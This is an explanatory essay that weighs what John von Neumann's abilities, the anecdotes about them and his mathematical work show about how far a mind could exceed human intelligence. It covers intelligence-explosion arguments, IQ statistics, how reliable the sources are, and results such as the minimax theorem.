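# John von Neumann and other exceptional scientists as evidence about how capable a mind can be

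## The argument from exceptional people to artificial minds

John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-American mathematician who grew up in Budapest and spent most of his career at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. By nineteen he had published the modern definition of the ordinal numbers. He went on to give quantum mechanics a mathematical framework, help found game theory, and shape the design of the digital computer. He also worked on the implosion bomb during the Second World War. People who write about the limits of intelligence mostly choose him as their example over Einstein, who is more famous and arguably changed physics more deeply. There are probably two reasons for this. Von Neumann contributed to so many fields that a gift for one subject does not easily explain his record, and his colleagues remarked above all on his speed, which is easy to imagine a machine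 exceeding. He is also part of the subject's history. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology approaching "some essential singularity", which the philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* (2010) as an early use of that word.

A *reference-point argument* is an inference from what the most capable known humans could do to what an artificial mind could do. The person serves as a benchmark, and the dispute is about how far a machine could surpass it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses von Neumann this way in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, where he sketches a future in which AI keeps improving at its recent pace and overtakes first ordinary people and then von Neumann.

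The argument was made before von Neumann became its usual example. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) used Newton instead. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby to cost many times more, but thought that spending a further small percentage would produce "the baby Newton and better". People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. He guessed 1978 as the date for all this.

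In 1965 Good defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition that later writers quote. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His definition requires a machine to far surpass even the cleverest person, so one that only matched von Neumann would not qualify. Good gave no measure for "far". Chalmers gives a rough one by reserving "superintelligence" for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

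A commenter on an internet forum stated the modern version of the argument in one sentence. The commenter reasoned that combining human genes at random was enough to produce von Neumann and that human neurons fire fewer than a thousand times a second, so there should be a path, perhaps a long one, to an intelligence "as strong as N Von Neumanns working together at M times speedup", with N and M both at least 1000. Another reader replied that the genes were not combined at random and that the process still took a long time.

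### From one brain to many machines

Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. A human brain of ordinary design, running on about 20 watts, produced von Neumann's work.
2. So a physical system can do what he did.
3. So people might be able to build a machine that matches him.
4. People can copy a machine and run it on faster hardware.
5. So machines could exceed all human researchers put together.

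Von Neumann's life supports only the first two steps. It is an *existence proof*, a single real case which shows that something is possible but not how far anyone could exceed it. The brain's physical specifications look modest. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists about 100 billion neurons that fire at most some hundreds of times a second, signals that travel at most some hundreds of metres a second, a power draw of about 20 watts, and a skull that everything has to fit inside. These figures describe human brains in general, and the argument assumes that von Neumann's was not very different.

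It also assumes that the brain is a purely physical system. Chalmers thinks the evidence favours this but does not entirely settle it. He points out that some well-known critics of artificial intelligence do not deny it. The physicist Roger Penrose, for instance, holds that no ordinary computation could reproduce human thought, but he accepts that the brain is a mechanism that exploits certain quantum processes. If he is right, people could in principle build something else that exploits those processes.

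The system that produced von Neumann's work included other people as well as his brain. He had governesses and private tutors, studied advanced calculus at fifteen under the analyst Gábor Szegő, and later worked at Göttingen under David Hilbert. Carlsmith remarks that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Von Neumann's case therefore shows what a 20-watt brain can do after other people have taught it the mathematics of the early twentieth century. Any healthy adult is enough to show that matter can think, and von Neumann only raises the level of ability we know is possible.

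Von Neumann's existence proves that a mind of his ability is possible, but it doesn't show whether people can build a machine to match him. Chalmers gives the usual reason for optimism: evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. He concedes that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history or enormous luck. He also distinguishes methods of making intelligence that people can easily improve, which he calls extendible, from methods that they cannot. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is brain emulation, the simulation of a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. An emulation of von Neumann would match him, and a more faithful emulation would still only match him. With a machine learning system, however, the makers could improve the learning algorithm and train for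 longer. The evidence for this step comes from the record of actual AI systems, not from von Neumann's biography.

The claims about speed rest on facts about computers. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates how much faster than a brain a computer could think. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, a ratio of at least ten million. If matching each neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, the computer would still be 10,000 times faster and could do a year of thinking in about 53 minutes. The estimate is a claim about what physics permits, and it covers only the signal that a neuron sends. It leaves out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires, for which no agreed figure exists.

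An ultraintelligent machine may need many parts as well as fast ones, and the number of parts would add to its cost. In the 1965 paper, Good put the pulse rate of computers at about a million times the brain's, but he still thought that such a machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with very many parts working at once. The passage is reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

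Sending a copy of an artificial mind costs almost nothing, but running a thousand copies takes a thousand times the hardware. The copies would also start with the same knowledge, and groups of people accomplish more than individuals partly because their members know different things. A critic of the many-von-Neumanns picture made this second point in a forum exchange. His opponent answered that the copies could specialise, so that one spent a few months on chemical engineering while another learned accounting. That seems a fair answer, though specialising would cause some delay.

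The final step, from many fast copies to more research than all humans produce, depends on how much extra thinkers speed up discovery. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person who ran ten times as fast would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner. In the discussion under the notes, one participant argued that the number of geniuses hardly matters to science. He reported that he had counted significant advances on four different lists and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, arguing that the scientific community cannot absorb most of what its members produce. Others answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and one who had worked on graphene said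 that each experiment in that field had to be much harder than the last.

The count is unpublished and should carry little weight by itself. But either explanation is a problem for step 5, because both imply that a thousand von Neumanns would produce far less than a thousand times his output.

### Possible, near the ceiling, or far below it

People who cite von Neumann may be making any of three claims. The first is that a mind of his level is possible. The second is that his level is near the *ceiling*, the highest level any physical mind could reach, so he shows roughly what to expect from the best machines. The third is that levels far above his are possible and would matter for research. His life establishes the first claim but leaves open whether he was near the ceiling or far below it, because the best result in a sample does not show where the limit lies, and every mind in this sample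 had to grow inside a human skull.

The case that minds could be far more capable than von Neumann's therefore rests on other evidence. Carlsmith argues that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", because the constraints on a brain (cell count, energy, signalling speed, memory) need not apply to an artificial system. He adds that the differences in ability among people, and between species, point the same way. *Human ≠ AGI*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), lists tasks that people do badly, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers and reasoning in four dimensions. People also do worse than one of the simplest algorithms at finding the longest route through a set of points, rather than the shortest. On those tasks the *human range*, the span from the least to the most able person, clearly stops short of the ceiling for the task. But these tasks are very different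 from proving theorems, and a high ceiling for arithmetic does not imply an equally high one for mathematical insight.

Good thought it "odds on" that machines faced no ceiling. If they did, he wrote, the best hope of an explosive development in science would be specially bred human geniuses, who might then remove the ceiling. Chalmers considers whether humans might be at the top of what is possible, or at a local peak with no easy path upwards, and finds neither idea very plausible in advance. These are thoughtful judgements about something nobody has measured.

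A mind could also be better than von Neumann's without being far better. Good's intelligence explosion requires each improvement in intelligence to bring a proportionate improvement in the ability to design the next mind, and Chalmers identifies this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. In his example of how it could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21%, so there would be minds above the human level but no explosion.

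"Far above" can also mean several things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that they can divide among themselves. It improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better.
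- A *quality superintelligence* can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

Bostrom holds that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so they could all achieve the same things in the long run, though they differ in what they can do directly.

The forum comment about N von Neumanns at M times speedup covers only the first two forms, not quality, because every mind in it is von Neumann's. The reference-point argument can therefore support a conclusion about superhuman capability even if his level is the ceiling on quality, provided that research goes faster with more and faster thinkers. A claim about minds that think better than he did needs evidence other than his case.

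### What a rank can and cannot measure

People often use terms from mental testing to describe how far von Neumann stood above others. An *IQ* score gives a person's rank on mental tests within a population. Test makers give the test to a reference sample and scale the results so that the average is 100 and, on most scales, the *standard deviation* (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. Someone with an IQ of 130 is therefore 2 SD above the average.

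A single score makes some sense because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians summarise this tendency as a *general factor*, or *g*, which describes differences among people. Some researchers regard g as an artefact of the statistics, and Chalmers warns that abilities that go together in humans may not do so in machines. Yampolskiy also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can perform, since there would be no point in including others.

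If scores follow a bell curve (the normal distribution), the share of people more than $z$ standard deviations above the average is

$$P(Z>z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_z^{\infty}e^{-t^2/2}\,dt.$$

This share shrinks faster and faster as $z$ grows:

| Distance above average | IQ | Rarity | Expected number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 SD | 130 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| +3 SD | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
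| +4 SD | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| +5 SD | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| +6 SD | 190 | 1 in a billion | 8 |

The lower rows are calculated from an assumed bell curve, and nobody knows whether the curve holds that far out. A reference sample of a few thousand people will usually contain no one at +4 SD, let alone +6. The bell shape is also partly a convention, because test makers choose the conversion that produces it. Small errors in the assumed shape make a large difference at these levels. If the curve were a tenth wider, the frequency of people at the level marked 190 would rise from one in a billion to about one in 40 million.

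Even if the curve did hold and von Neumann belonged in the bottom row, he would rank roughly first in a billion people, but his rank would not show how much more he could do than the person who ranks first in 32,000. He might solve the same problems a little sooner, or solve problems that the other person never would, and the two scores would be 190 and 160 in either case. The 30 points between those scores also don't measure the same amount of ability as the 30 points between 100 and 130.

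This weakens one of the arguments for minds far above the human level. If people with nearly identical brains differ enormously in what they can do, then small changes in design may have large effects, and a machine free of the brain's constraints might be far more capable than any person. But this argument depends on how much people differ, and IQ only ranks them. Chalmers faces the same difficulty in his own argument, because for almost any scale on which intelligence explodes, there is a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it does not. Saying how far von Neumann stood above other mathematicians requires measuring something else, such as how many problems he solved or how long he took to solve them.

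## What colleagues reported about von Neumann

Nobody seems to have tested von Neumann's abilities formally, so the evidence for his speed and memory is almost entirely stories. Some come from colleagues who described what they saw, and others from people who repeated what they had heard. A third group, which includes the most famous feats, appeared in print with no witness.

Paul Halmos, a mathematician who had been von Neumann's assistant, mixed all three kinds in *The Legend of John von Neumann* (1973). Near the start he warned that many of the stories "are undocumented and unverifiable" and that he would not repeat the warning each time. He kept them because he thought that even invented stories about a folk hero hint at what the man was like. Many later writers took their anecdotes from Halmos, often without his warning.

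### What the witnesses saw

Halmos witnessed one of the stories himself. Von Neumann was lecturing on rings of operators, a branch of algebra that he had largely created. He said that they can be classified as finite or infinite and as discrete or continuous, and that all four combinations occur. Then he asked himself whether they did. Many people in the audience had been learning the subject from him for some time, and they checked too. Halmos estimated that they took about two seconds for each case and about ten seconds in all, with some fumbling. Von Neumann said "Yes, they can" after two seconds and was two sentences further on before the others caught up.

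Halmos was in the room, and his story is one of the few that give a time for both von Neumann and his audience. It makes von Neumann about five times as fast as trained listeners. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who traces the legends in The Intrinsic Perspective's *John von Neumann Shot Lightning From His Arse*, finds this rather disappointing beside the feats usually quoted. The factor of five is also generous to von Neumann, because he had built the theory and probably had an example of each case ready. Halmos published his estimate sixteen years after von Neumann's death.

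Halmos also quotes George Pólya, who taught von Neumann in Zürich. Pólya called him the only student he was ever afraid of. Pólya said that if he stated an unsolved problem in a lecture, von Neumann was likely to come up afterwards with the complete solution on a slip of paper. In another version, on the quotation site Quotewise, Pólya says he told a seminar that a certain theorem was unproved and might be difficult, and five minutes later von Neumann raised his hand and wrote the proof on the blackboard. Neither version comes with a reference, and only the first describes a habit. Pólya probably did say something of the kind, perhaps more than once.

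Of the colleagues who described von Neumann, the physicist Eugene Wigner had known him longest, having been a year ahead of him at school in Budapest. In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Eugene Wigner by Thomas S. Kuhn* (1963), Wigner recalled that von Neumann used to talk to him about set theory on their walks. Wigner believed that scientists differ from other people mostly in interest and persistence, and much less in ability. He made an exception for von Neumann, whose brain he thought extraordinary. He was more restrained in an interview on the Nuclear Museum's website, calling von Neumann as great a mathematician as the last 25 or 30 years had produced.

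At 81, Wigner described one incident in an interview for Princeton University's *The Princeton Mathematics Community in the 1930s* (1985). He had told von Neumann about a surprising theorem whose proof he had not read. Von Neumann offered to prove it and first asked whether Wigner knew each of six other theorems. Wigner knew three. Von Neumann then gave a proof that used those three, without mentioning the others. This is more informative than a feat of arithmetic because von Neumann had to understand the surrounding mathematics well enough to build a proof from the theorems Wigner happened to know.

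Herman Goldstine, a mathematician who worked with von Neumann on early computers, gave similar examples to Princeton University's interviewers. He had watched von Neumann read mathematical papers about as fast as another person could run an eye down the page. Once, the mathematician Salomon Bochner got stuck while presenting a proof and offered to fetch the book that contained it. Von Neumann told him not to bother and proved the result himself. Another time, von Neumann and Goldstine had failed to prove certain bounds on eigenvalues (numbers that characterise a matrix). Goldstine later read that someone else had succeeded. When he told von Neumann the theorem, von Neumann went to the blackboard and proved it. Goldstine thought that knowing the result was true had somehow let von Neumann see the proof.

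In the eigenvalue story, the two men had first worked on the problem without success. Goldstine said that when von Neumann got stuck, he put the problem away, and might telephone with the answer at two in the morning or return to it weeks later. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), an obituary in *Life* magazine, quotes an unnamed member of the Institute for Advanced Study as saying that if you gave von Neumann a problem, "he either solved it right away or not at all." Blair added that problems he cared about, such as game theory, held his attention for much longer.

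### Opinions, with and without a source

Several famous colleagues judged von Neumann's ability without describing what they had seen. The best-known judgment came from Hans Bethe, who directed the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos during the war. He told *Life* that he had sometimes wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's did not "indicate a species superior to that of man". This was a physicist's tribute in an obituary, and Bethe said only that he had wondered about it, but people now quote it as if it were an expert opinion on biology. Blair also quotes a joke by the physicist Edward Teller, who called von Neumann one of the rare mathematicians who could "descend to the level of the physicist".

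By contrast, *A Notable Scientific Mind*, an obituary in *The Times* signed by the physicist Rudolf Peierls, described no feats at all. Peierls wrote that von Neumann was quicker than many physicists to grasp the changes that quantum mechanics brought. He also praised von Neumann's gift for explaining hard results to people outside the subject, and said he was not qualified to describe von Neumann's pure mathematics.

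A more specific remark is credited to Enrico Fermi, who supposedly told the physicist Herbert Anderson that von Neumann could calculate in his head ten times as fast as Fermi could, and that Fermi could do it ten times as fast as Anderson. People usually repeat the remark without citing anything Anderson wrote or said, and no original source has turned up. It also doesn't fit very well with the recollection of Goldstine, who had worked with both von Neumann and Fermi and thought they were probably the two quickest thinkers he had ever met, each in his own field.

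No original source has turned up for the praise people attribute to Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer either. Einstein probably did not know von Neumann well anyway. They worked in the same building, but Wigner did not think they had many discussions, and Blair described them as not intimate.

### The memory for books

The strongest report about von Neumann's memory comes from Goldstine's 1972 book *The Computer from Pascal to von Neumann*. Goldstine wrote that "as far as I could tell" von Neumann could read a book or article once and quote it back word for word years later. To test this, Goldstine asked him how Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* begins. Von Neumann immediately started reciting the first chapter and continued for ten or fifteen minutes, until Goldstine told him to stop.

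Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that this story, unlike many others, comes directly from the person involved. That is good reason to believe the recital took place, but weaker reason to believe von Neumann could have done the same with any book, because he had learned this one on purpose. Hoel found in Norman Macrae's biography that von Neumann had memorised the opening of the novel to improve his English before he came to America. He also learned chosen subjects from encyclopedias by heart, including the trial of Joan of Arc and the battles of the American Civil War. Halmos names the same two subjects when he describes the legends about von Neumann's memory.

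Goldstine therefore probably reported accurately what he heard but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reciting a dozen pages learned many years earlier is still far beyond most people. But it takes study as well as a good memory, and Macrae states that von Neumann did not have a photographic memory.

Goldstine saw something comparable at a lecture where von Neumann presented work he had published in German about twenty years before. Goldstine sat at the back and followed along in the German text. The lecture was a translation of it, word for word and symbol for symbol. This is less surprising than recalling someone else's prose would be, because von Neumann was recalling his own argument, in which each step helps to bring back the next.

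His memory also failed him in ordinary ways. Blair reported that he could rarely remember a name and bowed elaborately to new guests to hide it. His second wife, Klara, told an interviewer that she had once sent him for a glass of water and that he came back to ask where the glasses were, though they had lived in the house for seventeen years.

### Stories with no known witness

The most dramatic feats have the weakest sources.

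| Story | Who tells it | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| At six he divided one eight-digit number by another in his head | Blair, later Halmos | Nobody named |
| He memorised a column of the telephone book on sight | Blair, later Halmos | Nobody named |
| He solved in his head a problem for which scientists at the RAND Corporation wanted a new computer | Blair | An unnamed RAND scientist |
| He wrote a 50-page solution to a hard problem on a train to Chicago | Blair | An unnamed friend |
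| He leafed through a missile plan of several hundred pages, jotted down three figures and correctly rejected it | Blair | Nobody named |
| He beat his own computer at a calculation | Halmos | Nobody named |
| He worked out in minutes a formula that had taken a young scientist at the Aberdeen Proving Ground half a day | Halmos | Nobody named |

Hoel argues that the first two stories grew out of mistakes in later books. He thinks one popular author garbled a passage in Macrae's biography about multiplying eight-digit numbers, and another took Halmos's list of rumours for fact. But *Life* printed both stories in February 1957, before any of those books existed, so they cannot have begun that way. The early date does not make them true, however. Blair gave no source for either, and although he interviewed Klara, she married von Neumann in 1938 and could only have known about his childhood from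 him or his family. Hoel also mentions that von Neumann's grandfather performed arithmetic tricks, which von Neumann enjoyed exaggerating later in life.

The story that von Neumann could divide one eight-digit number by another in his head at age six does not include the number of decimal places, so it is unclear what he is supposed to have done. The answer to such a division is always between 0.1 and 10, so its whole-number part is a single digit. Finding that digit is easy, but finding eight decimal places is very hard.

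The Aberdeen story shows how an anecdote changes. In Halmos's version, a young scientist needs the value of a complicated expression for several cases. The first case takes him ten minutes, the second an hour with pencil and paper, and the third half a day with a desk calculator. He then asks von Neumann for help without mentioning that he already has the answers. Von Neumann mumbles his way through each case, and just before he finishes, the young man calls out the result: 2.31, then 7.49, then 11.06. Von Neumann is upset that an unknown beginner could outdo him and sulks until the young man confesses.

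Blair had clearly told the same joke sixteen years earlier, but his version takes place at a party, and the joker is a friend rather than a beginner, who has spent a week on the steps of "an obscure mathematical process". Blair quotes the friend as saying that von Neumann sulked for weeks. This version is probably closer to what happened, because it comes from someone who claimed to have been there. By 1973 the story included a military laboratory and three answers to two decimal places. Such precise details make an anecdote sound better documented than it is.

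### What two of the feats demand

Readers can check how hard some of these problems are. In Halmos's version of the fly puzzle, two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour. A fly travels back and forth between their front wheels at 15 miles an hour until the wheels meet. How far does it fly? The quick method is to see that the cyclists meet after one hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. When von Neumann answered instantly, the questioner assumed he had heard the trick before. "What trick?" he replied. He said that all he had done was sum the infinite series.

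The series comes from following the fly leg by leg. At first the fly and the oncoming cyclist approach each other at 25 miles an hour, so they meet after 20/25 = 4/5 of an hour, and the fly has covered 12 miles. Each cyclist has covered 8 miles in that time, which leaves 4 miles between them. That is one fifth of the original distance, so the second leg repeats the first at one fifth of the size, and so does every later leg. The total is

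$$12+\frac{12}{5}+\frac{12}{25}+\cdots=\frac{12}{1-\frac{1}{5}}=15.$$

A mathematician who notices the scaling needs only one division and a formula taught at school. Someone who simply added the legs would have 14.88 miles after three and could guess the total. Doing this in a second or two takes unusual fluency, but not a superhuman amount of calculation.

The story has a better source than most. Futility Closet's *The Hard Way* (2020) links to an old film in which Wigner tells it, with the physicist Max Born posing the puzzle. According to the online encyclopedia entry *fly between trains problem*, the puzzle seems to come from a book by the French mathematician Charles-Ange Laisant, who died in 1921. Von Neumann, who was fond of jokes, may have known the trick and been joking about the series.

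The race against the computer took place, according to Halmos, when the machine was ready for its first preliminary test. Someone suggested a fairly simple problem about powers of 2, von Neumann and the machine started together, and von Neumann finished first. Halmos gave the problem only roughly. It was "something of this kind": find the smallest power of 2 whose fourth digit from the right is 7. The solver can ignore everything beyond the last four digits, because the higher digits of a number never affect the lower digits of its double. Starting from 2^10 = 1,024 and doubling, the last four digits run

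1024, 2048, 4096, 8192, 6384, 2768, 5536, 1072, 2144, 4288, 8576, 7152.

The answer is therefore 2^21 = 2,097,152, which is eleven doublings from 1,024, a number most people in computing know. Many also know the later powers by heart. A quick person could work it out in well under a minute, and a computer on its first test may have lost time loading the problem or printing the answer. If the race happened, it is better evidence about the machines of the period than about the limits of a human brain.

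### What he could not do

In the 1984 interview, Wigner told what he called "a story against him". Wigner had mentioned to von Neumann that he had read about someone who could multiply two five-digit numbers in his head, and von Neumann wanted to try it. Wigner gave him two numbers. Von Neumann went to a corner, looked up and mumbled for about five minutes, then came back with the wrong answer.

Multiplying two five-digit numbers by the usual method takes 25 small multiplications, and doing it mentally means remembering all the partial sums while adding them. Von Neumann was a famous calculator and attempted this as an adult while a close friend watched, so the story is strong evidence against the one about the six-year-old. It also agrees with a passage Hoel quotes from Macrae, which says that von Neumann was no better than many other mathematicians at multiplying large numbers. Macrae thought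 von Neumann calculated so fast because he could draw on a large store of constants and equations. That would also explain why he did so well on problems with mathematical structure but badly on this multiplication, which had none.

Halmos found gaps in von Neumann's mathematics too, mainly in number theory and algebraic topology (the study of shapes by algebraic methods). Von Neumann once saw some colleagues looking at a rectangle with arrows drawn along its sides and asked what it was. It was the standard diagram of a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with arrows showing which edges to glue together. Most graduate students knew it. He told Goldstine that he had no facility at all in topology. Albert Tucker, a Princeton topologist who took part in both Princeton interviews, had watched him quickly prove a topological result and found the proof clumsy.

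Tucker also recalled a time when the mathematician Harold Kuhn, then a student, believed he had found a counterexample to a theorem in one of von Neumann's papers on economics. The theorem required a certain quantity to be a real number, and in Kuhn's example it was infinite. Von Neumann became angry and replied at once that he had been counting infinity as a real number when he wrote the paper. Tucker believed von Neumann was thinking very fast to get himself out of trouble.

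Von Neumann founded game theory, but he rarely played poker and, according to Halmos, usually lost. Ulam, a close friend, noticed that he lacked confidence. Ulam wrote, in a passage reproduced in The Intrinsic Perspective, that von Neumann greatly admired a few mathematicians and physicists for their intuition of new truths, and did not believe that he himself had this gift in the highest degree.

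### How much of the record to believe

A record like this will exaggerate von Neumann's ability even if every witness is honest, because people remember and repeat the occasions when he astonished them, not those when he left a problem unsolved. Friends of a man who has just died also choose flattering anecdotes to tell the magazine writers preparing his obituary, whereas Wigner told his story about the failed multiplication 27 years after the funeral.

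Retelling then makes the surviving stories more impressive, and von Neumann himself disputed one of them. According to a popular story, the mathematician Hermann Weyl gave a long and difficult proof in a lecture, and the young von Neumann raised his hand and offered one of about fifteen lines. When Goldstine asked him about it, von Neumann said it was not true, but a woman who had known him as a student in Göttingen insisted that it was. Goldstine could not recall which theorem it concerned when he told the story to the interviewers, so he suggested the Riemann–Roch theorem because he always had trouble with that one. A careless reader could easily repeat that detail as fact. Goldstine also warned the interviewers that he had probably misremembered some things.

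The reported ages are just as unreliable. Macrae says the mathematician Gábor Szegő coached von Neumann in 1915–16, when the boy was about twelve, but Hoel found that Szegő was away at the war in those years, so von Neumann was more likely fifteen or sixteen. Writers often show what a prodigy he was by mentioning that Szegő had tears in his eyes after meeting him. That story comes from Szegő's wife, who was at least close to the event.

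The core of the testimony is credible despite all this, because so many qualified people agree on it. Their agreement is stronger evidence if their reports are independent. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each report of exceptional quickness is three times as likely if von Neumann was exceptionally quick as it is if he was just one strong mathematician among many. Five independent reports then multiply the odds that he was exceptionally quick by 3^5 = 243, while five copies of one report multiply them by only 3. Halmos's sentence about eight-digit division and calculus is so close to the one in *Life* that the two should count as one source. Tucker called von Neumann the fastest brain he had ever seen, but he said this just after Wigner had talked about von Neumann's speed in the same conversation.

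Other reports are much harder to explain as copying. Pólya taught von Neumann in Zürich, Wigner knew him from school in Budapest, and Bethe worked with him at Los Alamos. All three knew many of the best scientists of the century, so when they called him unusually quick, they were comparing him with very quick people. Pólya admitted that he was afraid of a student, and Wigner described von Neumann as five times the mathematician he was. People don't say such things to make themselves look good. Wigner, Halmos and Goldstine also reported von Neumann's weaknesses, which makes their praise easier to trust.

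Von Neumann's colleagues even agree on odd details that a legend about a human calculator would be unlikely to include. Peierls wrote that after a talk with von Neumann one always felt that the problem was really simple. Halmos said much the same of von Neumann's lectures, and added that a couple of hours later the listener could no longer put the argument together. Goldstine remembered lectures so clear that nobody took notes, but when he got home he found that he had no idea how the proof went.

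The good witnesses agree that von Neumann took in and produced mathematical arguments faster than anyone else they knew, mostly in the fields he had mastered. They give little support to the legend of his perfect recall and prodigious arithmetic. Hardly any of them put a number on the difference between him and his colleagues. The only figures are Halmos's factor of about five and the factor of ten in the unsourced remark by Fermi. Both are small compared with the factor of 10,000 that some writers expect from electronic hardware.

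Halmos did not think speed and memory made von Neumann great. He compared them to the prowess of an athlete from a hundred years ago, which has no effect on the sport today.

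## What von Neumann achieved and where he fell short

Von Neumann's published work is firmer evidence than the stories about his speed, because anyone who knows the mathematics can still check it. Halmos counted more than 150 papers: about 60 in pure mathematics, 20 in physics, 60 in applied mathematics (which for him included statistics, game theory and computing) and a handful on other subjects. He also noticed that around 1940 von Neumann changed from a pure mathematician who understood physics to an applied mathematician who remembered his pure work. The early papers came very fast, with 45 between 1922 and 1932 according to *Three questions about John von Neumann* (Nathanson, 2023).

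A count of papers says little about how good they were, so it helps to look at what some of them did.

### Ordinals and games

According to *John von Neumann* (Bochner, 1958), von Neumann's career began in earnest with set theory and logic. Set theorists wanted to rebuild mathematics, including Georg Cantor's ordinal numbers, from a few explicit rules about collections, called axioms. The ordinals continue counting past the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes the first infinite position, ω, then ω + 1, and so on. Cantor had described an ordinal as what all similarly ordered collections have in common. Gathering all those collections into a single set would make this precise, but the axioms do not allow a set that large.

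In 1923 von Neumann avoided the problem by choosing one standard specimen for each position, much as people once defined the metre by a particular metal bar. His rule was that each ordinal is the set of all smaller ordinals:

$$0=\varnothing,\quad 1=\{0\},\quad 2=\{0,1\},\quad \ldots,\quad \omega=\{0,1,2,\ldots\},\quad \omega+1=\{0,1,2,\ldots,\omega\}.$$

Under von Neumann's definition, one ordinal is smaller than another exactly when it is a member of the other. The definition needs no calculation, and mathematicians still use it.

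His axioms for set theory were just as compact. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, notes that they take up little more than a page yet support practically all of modern mathematics. Around 1922 a journal editor sent his long manuscript on them to the set theorist Abraham Fraenkel because it "seemed incomprehensible". Fraenkel did not claim to understand all of it, but he saw that it was outstanding, invited the unknown author to visit, and told him to write a more informal introduction first.

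The minimax theorem of 1928 belongs to game theory, the mathematics of situations in which the best choice depends on what someone else chooses. Suppose Anna and Ben each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. Ben pays Anna according to this table:

| | Ben shows heads | Ben shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna shows heads** | Anna wins $2 | Anna loses $1 |
| **Anna shows tails** | Anna loses $1 | Anna wins $1 |

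If Anna always shows the same face, Ben will notice and she will lose $1 a round. So she should choose at random, showing heads with some probability $p$. Her average winnings are $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ when Ben shows heads and $-p+(1-p)=1-2p$ when he shows tails. These are equal at $p=\tfrac{2}{5}$, where both come to 20 cents. Anna can therefore guarantee herself an average of 20 cents a round, even if Ben knows her method. By the same calculation, if Ben shows heads two fifths of the time, he loses 20 cents a round on average whatever Anna does. Neither can do better against a competent opponent.

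Anyone who knows school algebra can solve this example. Von Neumann proved that the two guarantees meet in every game of this type, however many options the players have, as long as the number is finite and one player's gain is the other's loss. If $E(p,q)$ is Anna's average gain when she mixes her options in proportions $p$ and Ben mixes his in proportions $q$, then

$$\max_p\,\min_q\,E(p,q)=\min_q\,\max_p\,E(p,q).$$

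It is easy to show that the left side cannot exceed the right, but harder to show that the two are always equal. The French mathematician Émile Borel had already described strategies mathematically in 1921, as Ulam points out, but von Neumann supplied the general theorem. Economists took notice only after he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a book on the subject in 1944. Halmos thought one could argue that the book's extra 600 pages contained only what was needed to apply the mathematics of the 25-page article to economics.

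### Quantum mechanics and operator algebras

By 1926 physicists had two versions of quantum mechanics, Werner Heisenberg's with tables of numbers and Erwin Schrödinger's with waves. Paul Dirac had found a way to treat them together, but he relied on "improper functions" that no mathematician could define at the time. Von Neumann began publishing on the problem in 1927 and collected his answer in a book in 1932. (*Life* magazine's obituary, by Blair, has him writing the book at 23. That was his age for most of 1927, when the first papers came out, and he was 28 for most of 1932.)

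His answer was to describe each state of a physical system as an arrow of length 1 in a *Hilbert space*, which is like ordinary space but may have infinitely many dimensions. Each measurable quantity, such as energy, corresponds to an *operator*, a rule that turns every arrow into another one. The theory then gives the average result of many measurements. If $\psi$ is the state and $A$ the operator, the average is

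$$\langle A\rangle=\langle\psi,A\psi\rangle,$$

a number calculated from the original arrow and the one that $A$ turns it into. The difficulty was that position and momentum can take arbitrarily large values, and David Hilbert's existing theory of operators did not cover such quantities. Von Neumann extended it until it did, which made Dirac's improper functions unnecessary.

The work put other people's physics on a sound footing, though Ulam conceded that it contained no new physical idea. Wigner thought it alone would have given von Neumann a distinguished position in theoretical physics. Freeman Dyson, a younger physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, also admired the book, but in a passage quoted by Nathanson he recalled being surprised that nobody in the physics journals ever referred to it.

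The fourth result grew out of the third. Von Neumann began to study whole families of operators instead of one operator at a time, and he developed a theory of these families with Francis Murray, a younger mathematician. He called the families rings of operators, and he was lecturing on them when Halmos timed the audience. Mathematicians now call them von Neumann algebras. One can add and multiply their members like numbers, but the order of multiplication can matter.

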